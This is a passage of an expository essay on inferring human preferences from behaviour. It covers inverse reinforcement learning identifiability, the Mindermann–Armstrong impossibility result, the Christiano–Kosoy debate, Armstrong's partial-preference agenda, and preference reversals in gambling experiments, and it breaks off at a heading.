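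The result that makes fragments look like ideal evidence requires Ann to judge the crossing without thinking about where the boat is taking her, which is hard to do. Skalse and colleagues also warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Softmax errors become rarer as the gap in value grows, so the error rate measures the gap. Error-free comparisons would reveal only the order of the values, so they contain less information than noisy ones.

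When outcomes depend on chance, choices can reveal the average reward of an option without revealing the reward for each outcome. Suppose a road is jammed on half of all mornings, and a commuter's reward is −10 for a jam and 0 for a clear run, so the road averages −5. She would make the same choices if her reward were −5 either way, or if it were −136.25 for a jam and 126.25 for a clear run. Now suppose the council fixes a junction and jams fall to 10% of mornings. The road's average reward becomes −1 under the true rewards, stays at −5 if she gets −5 either way, and becomes 100 if the rewards are −136.25 and 126.25. Other pairs that fit her earlier choices could give any average at all.

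Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. If the probabilities of an action's outcomes have changed, the old behaviour puts no limit on the average reward that a compatible reward function can assign to that action. The proof allows rewards to depend on the outcome. If they can depend only on the situation and the action, this problem does not arise, but the ferry problem remains.

How much this matters depends on what the AI is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between copying someone's behaviour and understanding her motives. A robot that learns to stack boxes from a warehouse worker doesn't need to know why the worker stacks them that way. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of evidence are good enough for finding the best policy in the environment the evidence came from. An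 AI meant to help people in circumstances they have never faced needs to know more about their motives.

### Closing the gap by assumption

Economists often fix the reward of one action in each situation and measure the other rewards against it. If we assume that staying on the mainland and living on the island both have a reward of 0, Ann's choices imply that the ferry has a reward of −1. If we assume instead that living on the island has a reward of −0.5, her choices imply a reward of 3.5 for the ferry. Both accounts fit her choices perfectly, so her existing behaviour can't show which assumption is right.

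Sometimes there is a natural choice of which reward to fix. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read fiction online in instalments. Readers can always give up on a story, so the researchers set the reward for giving up at 0, with no further reward afterwards. This let them separate the pleasure of the current chapter from the hope of a better one later. The assumption seems reasonable, though giving up is presumably worth more to a reader who has another good book waiting.

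Another option is to assume that rewards depend only on the situation a person is in, not on what she does there. Rawat and Rust report an experiment with a simulated four-legged "ant". A system trained to imitate walking failed completely when the experimenters disabled two legs. A system that had learned a reward function in a form designed to carry over to new conditions developed a crawling gait instead. The guarantee behind that method holds only if rewards depend on the situation alone and actions have predictable results. That assumption about rewards may suit an ant whose only aim is to move forward, but it doesn't suit Ann, because staying and going start from the same situation and have different rewards under both of her possible reward functions.

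A statistician can also use a fixed mathematical rule to pick one reward function from the set. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a least-squares rule and proves how quickly estimates from limited data approach the chosen function. This guarantee is useful to anyone who needs a stable answer, but more data will bring the estimate closer to the chosen function even if Ann's real reward function is a different one in the set.

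### Watching people in more than one setting

The new ferry route immediately separated the two reward functions, and Cao and colleagues prove that this works generally. They consider two people with the same rewards who live in different environments or discount the future at different rates. If the environments or discount rates differ enough, the two people's behaviour together determines the rewards, except for a constant that could be added to all of them. That constant is harmless here because it changes no choices.

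"Enough" means that the two families of possible shifts, one left by each setting, have nothing in common except constants. The old and new ferry routes pass this test, and so would a change in patience. If Ann had a twin with the same tastes and a discount of 0.5, the twin would still value going at −1 if they disliked the crossing. If they loved it, the twin would value going at 3.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 3, since an endless stay on the dreary island would now lower her total value by only 1 unit.

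In practice the settings have to differ substantially. Suppose the new boat returns to the mainland only 1% of the time and otherwise leaves Ann on the island. In principle her choices still identify her rewards, but she would take the boat 11.3% of the time if she disliked the crossing and 11.5% if she loved it. We would have to watch tens of thousands of choices to tell the difference reliably. Cao and colleagues make the same point in terms of linear equations, where small errors in the measured behaviour can become large errors in the solution.

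The theorem also assumes that the rewards stay the same when the setting changes. This is reasonable for a commuter whose usual road closes for a week, but less obviously so for someone who moves to another country, because the move may change what she enjoys. Rawat and Rust also describe experiments of this kind as a luxury, since researchers can seldom rearrange people's lives to see how they react.

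### Imperfect demonstrators with a known margin of error

We may know roughly how good people are at something without knowing exactly how they go wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of knowledge instead of the softmax rule. Its method starts with a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour can fall short of the best possible. It then keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, and discards the rest.

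Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the remaining set. It is certain to shrink if she does enough that is new and her cap is small enough. For example, suppose earlier demonstrators have covered 50 combinations of situation and action, and the newcomer spends 20% of her time on others. A cap below 0.2/50 = 0.004 is then sufficient. (The number is small because the method scales all the rewards so that they add up to 1.)

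Nobody in the group has to be close to perfect. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one shortcut and otherwise took the ordinary route. They recovered a reward function from the demonstrations, then measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of the best possible under that function. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a standard softmax-based method it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treated whatever the demonstrators did most often as what they wanted most.

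A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one arithmetic tool and made mistakes with the other four. Kim and colleagues checked how often the trained model scored a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one. The rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five. The softmax-based method averaged 32.3%, which is worse than chance.

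The theory guarantees that, with suitable demonstrators, the best behaviour will be nearly best under every reward function that remains, which is weaker than recovering the true rewards. A function that gives the same reward to everything always remains, because nobody can make a mistake under it. Kim and colleagues avoid such functions by choosing the one that most favours the demonstrators over some policy known to be bad.

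Someone also has to choose the caps. If a cap is too small, the method may rule out the true reward function, and if it is too large, the method learns little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous caps and tightening them while checking performance, but say better methods are still needed.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Someone new to a town may try every restaurant before she settles on a favourite. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an observer who sees which restaurants she picks but not how much she enjoys the meals.

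They first assume only that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average loss, compared with always going to the best restaurant, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by simply guessing that her favourite is the restaurant she visited last. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the observer's total loss over any period is at most 1 more than the limit on hers.

But the observer may learn nothing else. Suppose a diner goes to the same Thai restaurant every night from the beginning. She would have no regret whether the Thai food were wonderful and everything else inedible or all the restaurants were equally good. If the Thai place were closed, an assistant would not know where else to book.

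The observer can instead assume that she follows the softmax rule throughout, using her current beliefs about the restaurants, and that those beliefs approach the truth. Her early mistakes then make up a shrinking share of the record. If she ends up choosing Thai, Italian and Indian food 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and σ is 1, Thai is worth log(60/30) ≈ 0.69 more to her than Italian and log(60/10) ≈ 1.79 more than Indian. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if she learns fast enough and keeps trying every option at least occasionally, the observer's average error tends to zero.

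For choices that affect later situations, the method recovers Q rather than the immediate rewards. The observer must also choose the total of the Q values in each situation beforehand. This total is one free number per situation, the same amount of freedom that Cao and colleagues found. So watching someone learn to take the ferry would still not show whether she likes the crossing.

### Choices under uncertainty

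*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that people's choices can reveal more about their preferences when they are uncertain about the outcome. For example, if tests leave a 15% chance that a patient is having a heart attack, a doctor's decision whether to treat tells us something about how she weighs unnecessary treatment against a missed heart attack. If the tests had settled the question, every competent doctor would make the same decision, and we would learn nothing about how she weighs those mistakes.

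Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a sick one. A doctor who minimises her expected loss treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If she starts treating at 10%, she regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. An observer who knows this rule can therefore infer her preferences from the probability at which she starts treating.

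Laidlaw and Russell calculate how many decisions this takes. To find c to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being wrong, it is enough to see

log(2/δ) / (p ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, it takes about 740. If every case is clear-cut, no method can find c reliably, however many decisions it has to work with.

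The approach also works when the decision-maker makes some kinds of systematic mistakes. A doctor in a busy emergency room may look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, the number of decisions needed hardly changes. If the observer doesn't know which measurements she ignores, the number can grow with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε, and the proof needs a further technical condition. But if the observer knows only that her expected cost is close to the lowest possible, even unlimited data won't determine c exactly. Kim and colleagues rely on this kind of knowledge, which helps explain why their method returns a set of reward functions rather than a single one.

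The analysis also assumes that the observer knows the true probability of a heart attack in each case, and that the doctor responds to probabilities as expected-utility theory requires, though real people often don't. It covers only single decisions between two options, so it doesn't apply to a doctor who orders another test before deciding.

### How long people take to decide

When someone always picks the same option, the time she takes may still show how strongly she prefers it. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists often use for quick decisions, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. The stronger the preference, the faster the evidence builds up. With a threshold of 1 and a standard amount of noise, a person whose preference has strength 2 picks her favourite 98.2% of the time and takes an average of 0.48 time units. If the strength doubles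 to 4, she picks it 99.97% of the time, which would be hard to distinguish from 98.2% in a short series of choices, but her average time falls by almost half, to 0.25.

To infer Ann's preferences from how long she takes to choose, the observer has to assume that her threshold stays the same from one question to the next, and subtract the time she spends reading the question and pressing the button. If she takes a long time to choose between two holidays, she may like them about equally, or she may have stopped to answer the phone.

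## The view that behaviour cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Every method in the last section needed some knowledge of how people decide, even if only a limit on how badly they decide. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that an observer without any such knowledge could see what a person does in every possible situation and still have no idea what she wants. Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one, but Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this doesn't help here.

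An observer who doesn't know a person's decision rule cannot separate that person's preferences from their mistakes, no matter how many environments the observer sees them in. This problem is worse than the one Rawat and Rust describe, where the observer knows the rule and can mostly resolve the ambiguity by seeing the person in two sufficiently different environments.

### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong model a person as a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns R into her policy, p(R). The planner contains all of her skill, biases and bad habits. An observer can learn p(R) by watching her, but never sees p or R separately.

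Like Cao and colleagues, they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so watching her longer would add nothing.

They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To see this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. If Tom drinks coffee every morning, this planner makes his behaviour consistent with loving coffee, hating it, or having any other preference.

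Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function at all. Mindermann and Armstrong regard this as a case of David Hume's point that you can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. The gap also appears in the probabilities. To work out how well a reward function explains a policy, the observer has to calculate

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p),

where P(p) is the probability of each planner before any behaviour comes in. Somebody has to choose those probabilities.

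### Three explanations of a cup of coffee

The machine in Tom's office serves coffee and tea, and he always takes coffee. Here are three explanations.

| Explanation | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Planner | What to bring him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants coffee and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Coffee |
| He hates coffee and always chooses the worst | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Tea |
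| He doesn't care and takes coffee by reflex | 0 | 0 | Takes coffee whatever the rewards | Whichever is cheaper |

All three explanations predict coffee every morning with certainty. An observation changes the odds between two explanations only if they gave it different probabilities, so an assistant that starts out thinking Tom is 20 times as likely to love coffee as to hate it will think the same after 10,000 cups. If a is the probability that Tom wants coffee and b the probability that he hates it, bringing him coffee has an expected reward of a − b, compared with 0 for tea, and watching him never changes a or b.

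Asking Tom whether he loves coffee doesn't solve the problem, because talking is behaviour too, and the policy already includes it. Tom would say yes, but a man who hated coffee and always chose the worst option might say the same, because that would get him more coffee. One commenter on the result suggested using people's remarks about their own failings, such as wishing they were exercising instead of watching television, to identify which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Armstrong replied that we first have to assume that they are telling the truth. That is a mild assumption to make about Tom, but his behaviour can't confirm it.

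*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by Armstrong, compares this with a theory of gravity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The two theories make the same predictions, so no experiment could distinguish them, but an engineer could use either. Two explanations of a person's preferences can also agree on every prediction, but they can require an AI to do opposite things.

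A reader of the essay offered a less artificial pair of explanations than Tom's. Someone drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. Perhaps he would rather not drink coffee and drinks it only because he can't wake up without it. Or perhaps he really wants heroin, since he would be happy and want more if he tried it, and he is making a mistake by not trying it. Most of us find the first explanation plausible and the second appalling, but both rely on a theory about his errors to claim that his behaviour doesn't reflect what he wants.

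Advertising raises the same difficulty. Suppose a woman drinks water until she sees a manipulative advertisement, and then buys a fizzy drink. She may be rational throughout and want the fizzy drink whenever she has seen the advertisement, or she may want water throughout and buy the fizzy drink against her own wishes. If an AI concludes that she is always rational, it will count successful manipulation as giving her what she wants.

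### How much an AI could lose

Regret is the value lost by acting on the wrong preferences. If V*_R is the best total reward anyone could achieve under R, and V_R^π is what the policy π achieves, then

Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V_R^π.

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any policy an AI follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible across all policies and reward functions. Mindermann and Armstrong apply this to an AI that knows a person's behaviour but nothing about her planner.

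The half comes from comparing any reward function with its exact opposite. Whatever the AI gains under one, it loses under the other, so its two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst possible results. At least one regret must therefore be half that gap or more.

For example, coffee might be worth 1 to Tom and tea −1, or the other way round. If the assistant brings coffee, its regret is 0 in one case and 2 in the other. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 in both cases, and it can't guarantee anything better. This is only a bound on the worst case. An assistant that correctly assumes nearly everyone who drinks coffee likes it will do much better on average, but the theorem doesn't justify that assumption.

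### Why simplicity does not help

Most people think "he likes coffee" is the obvious explanation and the others are contrived. We reject the angels for a similar reason. Mindermann and Armstrong test this intuition by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

There is a limit to how simple an explanation can be. A program that produces p and R needs only a few more lines to apply one to the other and produce π. So no explanation that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three explanations come very close to that limit:

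- a planner that produces π whatever the rewards, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

These are the general versions of reflex, love and hatred. Each needs only the program for π and a few extra lines. If the shortest program for everything Tom would ever do were a billion bits long, each explanation might be a hundred bits longer, and no explanation that fits his behaviour could be much shorter than a billion bits. Simplicity therefore gives us no good reason to choose between these explanations or to look for another.

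Suppose we had a realistic account of Tom, made up of a planner p with all his actual biases and a reward function R. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p with −R behaves exactly like p with R, because the two minus signs cancel. So there is another account, only a few characters longer, that fits Tom's behaviour equally well but in which he wants the opposite of everything he really wants.

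Programmers routinely do something similar. One route planner can maximise rewards while another minimises costs, and both will choose the same roads. If you read the costs as rewards, the second program behaves like a driver who wants to be in traffic jams but is very bad at finding them.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true account of Tom takes one character and every other account is very long, but they would need to know the true account first. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as swapping a sign have short programs.

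They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time would penalise a planner that searches for the highest reward, because it has to run π once for every available action, but it wouldn't penalise the reflex explanation, which runs as fast as π does. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the rewards alone, doesn't help because the three explanations already include the simplest possible version of each. Requiring the planner and rewards to be about equally complex would still allow an explanation in which Tom acts by reflex in half of all situations and chooses greedily in the other half.

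### Is the true account more complicated?

Mindermann and Armstrong go further and conjecture that a realistic account of a person is much more complicated than these three, so that a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their main reason is that a realistic account has to specify the person's mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account would have to say how strong the effect is for each product and each person. The three simple explanations contain no such detail, since the person never loses any reward under reflex or love, and loses the same amount at every step under hatred.

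People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. In experiments on a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So an account of Tom's mistakes would also reflect the judgments of whoever wrote it.

A critic on LessWrong objected that a realistic account can be very complicated and still be the simplest one available. Tom's behaviour comes from a brain that has wants and makes plans, so perhaps the shortest program for his behaviour works by calculating those wants and plans. The reflex explanation contains that program, so it would then contain the realistic account too. The critic also thought the argument proved too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and nobody concludes that simplicity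 is useless in physics just because they could always use a "law" that lists everything that happens.

Armstrong answered with a comparison to compressed files. Suppose one file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture and a second, very elaborate one. The second file must be larger unless the elaborate picture is easy to work out from the shared one. In this comparison, the shared picture is Tom's behaviour and the elaborate one is a record of his mistakes. So far nobody has found an easy way to work out his mistakes from his behaviour.

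I don't think this objection settles the matter, though the critic is right that the conjecture is unproved. The objection doesn't rule out the mirror image. Even if the shortest program for Tom's behaviour does calculate his wants, reversing every sign adds only a few characters, and changing the programming language can easily alter the length by more than that. A physicist can ignore such differences because they don't affect any prediction.

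Reviewers for NeurIPS (2018), a leading machine-learning conference, raised a related doubt in reviews published alongside the paper. One reviewer thought the regret result added little to Everitt's and that the argument about simplicity was the real contribution, but wanted a better defence of the assumption that a record of mistakes is complex. The reviewer found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score. Another reviewer complained that no human performed a task in the paper, and that existing methods work well enough despite the ambiguity.

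### Assumptions that have to come from somewhere else

It's a mistake to pay more for chocolate because of your social security number, but not because it tastes better. A record of purchases, however long, doesn't contain that distinction. Mindermann and Armstrong call the beliefs we need to make it "normative assumptions". A formal definition of preference therefore has to include some of these assumptions or use something other than behaviour.

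Armstrong says that two bits of information would be enough to rule out reflex, love and hatred as explanations in their pure forms. But slightly less extreme explanations would take their place, such as one in which Tom acts by reflex at work and chooses greedily at home. If we ruled these out one at a time, we would end up writing the true account by hand. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few well-chosen assumptions and plenty of data will rule out the remaining wrong explanations.

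Researchers already make assumptions like this. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the result and points out that methods based only on behaviour inevitably rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions. Some researchers estimate this relationship from tasks in which they think they know the reward. For example, one team estimated drivers' skill by assuming that they didn't want to hit obstacles. That assumption is very safe, but the estimate depends on it, because a driver who wanted to hit the obstacles and never did would be unskilled.

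People can easily make such an assumption without noticing. To train a system to detect clickbait, a programmer collects articles that people click on but don't really want to read. In choosing them, the programmer judges what readers really want and builds that judgement into the system, even though the work feels like routine data collection. Armstrong doesn't object to this where people broadly agree, but he expects systems built this way to do badly in unfamiliar situations.

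### People understand one another anyway

The obvious reply is that people work out what others want every day. If Tom's colleague sees him run for a bus, she knows he wants to catch it. Tom will agree if she asks, and her guess helps her predict what he will do if he misses the bus.

Armstrong's explanation is that evolution gave people similar built-in ways of interpreting behaviour, so two observers of Tom reach similar conclusions about what he wants, as does Tom when he considers himself. Their agreement shows that they make the same assumptions, not that they deduced Tom's wants from his behaviour alone.

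One commenter objected to the impossibility argument by comparing values to the files on a computer. A complete physical description of a computer doesn't mention files, so you could use the same argument to "prove" that computers have none. But files are still a useful way of describing what a computer does. The commenter suggested, as a rough assumption, that what people do serves their values better than most other things they could have done. That would rule out the interpretation in which Tom hates coffee, but it wouldn't tell us whether a particular cup was one of his mistakes.

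Shared assumptions are probably good enough for an assistant that orders drinks. Armstrong worries about powerful AI systems that change the world in ways nobody has experienced, because our ways of interpreting people's behaviour work well only in fairly typical situations. These ways of interpreting behaviour also vary somewhat between cultures, so programmers who rely on their own may not notice where others would disagree.

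### Christiano's easy problem

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without the theorem. In what he calls the "easy goal inference problem", we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Even with these advantages, Christiano thought the problem was wide open.

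More accurate models of people don't solve the problem of separating preferences from mistakes. An AI with a perfect model of a weak chess player would play exactly as she does, including the blunders. To play better on her behalf, it needs to know which moves are blunders. The AI needs a model of her errors to decide what to copy and what to discard, so Christiano regards that model as the main part of the problem rather than a detail to add later.

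In chess it is easy to tell a player's mistakes from her preferences because we know that she wants to win. Christiano agrees that inference works in narrow areas where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of error is about right, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that it would work for designing a city. If a mayor builds a motorway through an old neighbourhood, she may have overlooked what the residents would lose, or she may have understood it perfectly and cared more about traffic. A system can predict every decision she makes without determining which explanation is correct.

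Ordinary machine learning improves a model by comparing its predictions with what happens, but there is no similar test for whether a model has correctly labelled something as a mistake. Christiano suspects that a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone wants an AI to pursue for them.

### Scientists among the aliens

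Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, was more hopeful. Her example is a newly discovered intelligent alien species with its own values and biases. The aliens are happy to help us study them, and thousands of brilliant people work on the problem for generations. Kosoy thinks these researchers would very likely reach a satisfactory understanding of what the aliens value. They could then do the same with a second species and a third. By that point the work would resemble discovering physical laws, a process we think we can describe mathematically and automate.

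Kosoy finds it hard to believe that nobody outside a species could ever learn its values, because it would then be unclear how one human could learn another's. Like Nesov, Kosoy also points to people who notice their own mistakes. Kosoy observes that they usually say "it was stupid of me" and not "I don't know what I want".

Christiano replied that he was already assuming unlimited powers of inference, and that the difficulty was specifying what problem to apply them to. In physics, the problem is to predict what happens. For values, Kosoy suggested, roughly, looking for the goal that the agent pursues most intelligently. But everyone perfectly pursues the goal of doing exactly what they do. A penalty on complicated goals might exclude that one. Kosoy expected the right theory to balance how intelligently the agent pursues a goal against how complicated the goal is, but hadn't yet worked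 out the details.

One of Kosoy's examples shows how such a theory might separate a want from a mistake. A patient thinks it 90% likely that homeopathy works better than conventional medicine, but a careful trial has found the opposite. If he has to choose quickly, he takes the homeopathic pill without thinking through what the trial means. If he has time to think, he may work it out and take the conventional one. Kosoy's method gives more weight to what he does after thinking, which implies that he wants whichever pill works. This is sensible, but it assumes that thinking for longer brings people closer to what they want. Most people would accept that assumption, but it is a normative one.

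Armstrong reversed the thought experiment by imagining an alien who studies us. She notices that people say different things in calm private conversation and in emotional public speeches, and decides that the speeches express what they really want. If we calmly explain that the opposite is true, she ignores us because she discounts what people say calmly. If we make the same point in an emotional speech, she notices that it sounds forced.

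One reader objected that the alien might be right, because emotion sometimes lets people say what they would otherwise hold back. Another suggested that the alien watch what people trade instead of listening to speeches. Armstrong answered that she would then see people miss many chances to make money, and might conclude that humans don't want to be rich.

Kosoy is probably right that patient scientists would end up with an account that satisfied both them and the aliens. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the scientists would bring assumptions about thinking, honesty and error. The aliens' agreement would be some evidence that those assumptions suited them. But a wrong assumption can also survive a lot of friendly correction, as in Armstrong's example.

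### Looking inside

The theorem applies only to what a person does, so another response is to look at how she does it. Mindermann and Armstrong give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards in Bob's hand would beat her, but Bob is betting as though he has it. Alice can either fold or call and compare hands, and she calls.

She may want Bob's money, in which case she has estimated her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above half. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a big hand, in which case she has estimated her chance from his behaviour and calls because it is below half. The action is the same, but the calculations differ, so someone who could read them would know what she wanted.

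In real life we could also watch Alice play other hands, or listen to what she tells her friends. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a later essay by Armstrong, accepts this but points out that we would be interpreting her in the usual human way. There could in principle be a being who wanted Bob but behaved exactly like a money-lover in every situation, and reading the calculation could reveal even this hidden preference.

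Examining the calculation behind a person's behaviour only separates preferences from mistakes if we know what the parts of the calculation stand for. A line of code labelled "chance of winning" might measure something else, and the parts of a brain have no labels at all. The parts of artificial neural networks are also unlabelled, but researchers can inspect all of them, which makes these networks a good test case. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) looked for the calculations inside small trained networks. It found many different sub-networks that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each one, even under strict tests of cause and effect.

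*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as the same kind of problem that affects explanations based on behaviour. When several explanations fit equally well, they can disagree about cases nobody has examined. Still, different accounts of a calculation can agree about what somebody wants. Two descriptions of Alice's brain might place her estimate of the odds in different cells but agree that she wanted the money. Looking inside the brain provides evidence that behaviour doesn't, but somebody still has to decide which part of what they find is a preference.

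### Armstrong's plan

People carry simplified models of situations in their heads, and within those models they label some outcomes as better than others, as in "I don't want to go down that alley in case I get mugged." Armstrong calls these partial preferences and proposes to build a person's utility function out of them. He explicitly chooses to define preferences this way and doesn't claim to have discovered what they really are, so the definition is a normative assumption. Because the models are inside the person, the theorem no longer applies.

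Philosophers sometimes treat a system as having beliefs and goals in order to predict it, an approach Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. *preferences as an instinctive stance* describes a different reason for doing so, which is to find out what people want in order to satisfy them. The best account for one purpose may not be the best for the other.

In rough outline, the construction has the AI find a person's partial preferences and how strongly she holds them, partly by considering how she would answer short questions that don't push her into an unusual state of mind. The AI groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, change the weights of the others. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes this as working from the top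 level down, with the procedure changing after each level.

Suppose Tom's liking for coffee has a weight of 3 and his wish to sleep well has a weight of 2. Coffee spoils his sleep, but the sum still favours coffee. Tom would also like to depend less on caffeine. If that wish cuts the weight of his liking by more than a third, the sum favours tea. His behaviour at the machine is the same whether or not the wish has this effect.

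The inferred preferences are supposed to exclude the person's beliefs. If a woman wants to date a man because she thinks it would make her happy and respected, the AI records a preference for being happy and respected. If she is wrong, it steers her away from him.

Armstrong has described value learning as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and gave his plan at least a 10% chance of being a workable route to safe AI. He was optimistic partly because he thought we could extract the assumptions people use to interpret one another, then apply them to anyone. A critic in the discussion replied that those assumptions are just as hard to identify as the preferences. The assumptions are also sometimes wrong. For example, Tom's colleague might think he wants a promotion, but would change her mind if she thought about it more. An AI that copied her present way of judging would copy her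 error.

Armstrong conceded that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting partial preferences, but he didn't think either was impossible, because neuroscientists could study people's mental models directly. The critic asked which techniques he had in mind and predicted that most neuroscientists would say they couldn't do this within ten years. Armstrong admitted that he had been a bit glib and that this was close to science fiction for the moment.

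Even a perfect brain scanner would leave some decisions to its users. When Tom imagines what his colleague wants, his brain contains a model of her that includes her likes and dislikes, and the AI mustn't mistake them for Tom's. The AI also has to decide whether reflexes express values. Armstrong thinks they don't, but that a person's attitude to her own reflexes does.

Extending partial preferences to new situations raises further questions. Another commenter valued conscious experiences that feel good, but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do this, and thought the answer would have to come from working out what the person's concepts refer to. The critic who doubted that anyone could identify partial preferences had similar concerns, but was more optimistic about this plan than any other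 approach to value learning.

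## The view that people have no settled preferences to infer

Christiano also doubted that people have settled preferences to infer. When Kosoy said that people imperfectly pursue real values, Christiano replied that neither his own behaviour nor anyone else's seemed to fit a utility function, which maps states of affairs to how much the person likes them. Questions would reveal many things he likes and dislikes, but his answers wouldn't define such a function. If he is right, an AI with perfect data and unlimited computing power might still find no settled answer about what Ann prefers.

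### People who are not maximising anything fixed

Christiano listed some simple ways this could happen, and expected real people to be messier than any of them.

A person may consist of several processes that want different things. Suppose Ann has three moods, each with a perfectly consistent ranking of holidays.

| Mood | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restless | Mountains | Sea | City |
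| Tired | Sea | City | Mountains |
| Sociable | City | Mountains | Sea |

If she is in each mood on a third of days, she picks the mountains over the sea two days out of three, the sea over the city two days out of three, and the city over the mountains two days out of three. Her usual choices form a circle, even though she makes no mistake in any mood.

What people want also changes over time. At 25, Tom wants to spend his money on travel, and at 60 he will wish he had bought a house. An AI that manages his savings has to favour one of these wishes, even if neither is based on a mistake.

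People's preferences may depend on which options are available. Suppose Tom thinks it greedy to take the largest slice of cake, so he takes the second largest. Offered a small slice and a medium one, he takes the small one. If someone adds a large slice, he takes the medium one. We could still give Tom a fixed ranking by counting "a medium slice when it is the largest" as a separate outcome. But if any change of circumstances can create a new outcome, no behaviour could count as evidence against fixed preferences.

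Reflection may not settle people's preferences either, because people have conflicting wishes about what to want, and the order in which they consider them can change what they end up wanting. Suppose Ann's wish to take the job abroad and her wish to look after her father both have a weight of 3. She would like to feel less guilt, which would halve the weight of looking after her father, but she would also like to be less ambitious, which would halve the weight of the job. Her wish for the job supports the first change, and her wish to look after her father supports the second. Each change happens only if the wish supporting it is at least as strong as the wish it would weaken. If Ann thinks about guilt first, the weight of looking after her father drops to 1.5, which is too low to reduce her ambition, so she takes the job. If she thinks about ambition first, she stays at home. A definition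 based on long reflection, such as Christiano's, would return whichever answer its hypothetical environment happened to produce.

### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

Tom can have a 90% chance of £10 or a 20% chance of £45. Both pay £9 on average, and he chooses the 90% chance. Later, he says the safer gamble is worth £8 to him and the riskier one £12. A dealer could sell him the riskier gamble for £12, let him swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for £8, which would leave Tom with no gamble and £4 less.

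Psychologists call this a preference reversal. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments in which people chose between pairs of bets like these and later bid for each bet separately. In the first, 127 of the 173 subjects (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds. People choosing between two bets have no natural starting point, so the size of the prize affects their choices less. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought this counted against expected utility as a description of what people do, though they didn't think anyone had to call it irrational.

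The economists Grether and Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit this work, at least as it applied to economics. One suspicion was that people would be more careful if real money depended on their answers. Subjects who had chosen the safer bet priced the riskier one higher 56% of the time without such incentives and 70% of the time with them. The opposite reversal occurred 11% and 13% of the time, respectively. Grether and Plott wrote that, taken at face value, such data suggest that "no optimization principles of any sort" lie behind even the simplest human choices.

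Many psychologists concluded that people construct their preferences when asked, rather than recalling ones they already have. On this view, people construct them differently when asked for a price than when asked to choose.

### How much of this is noise

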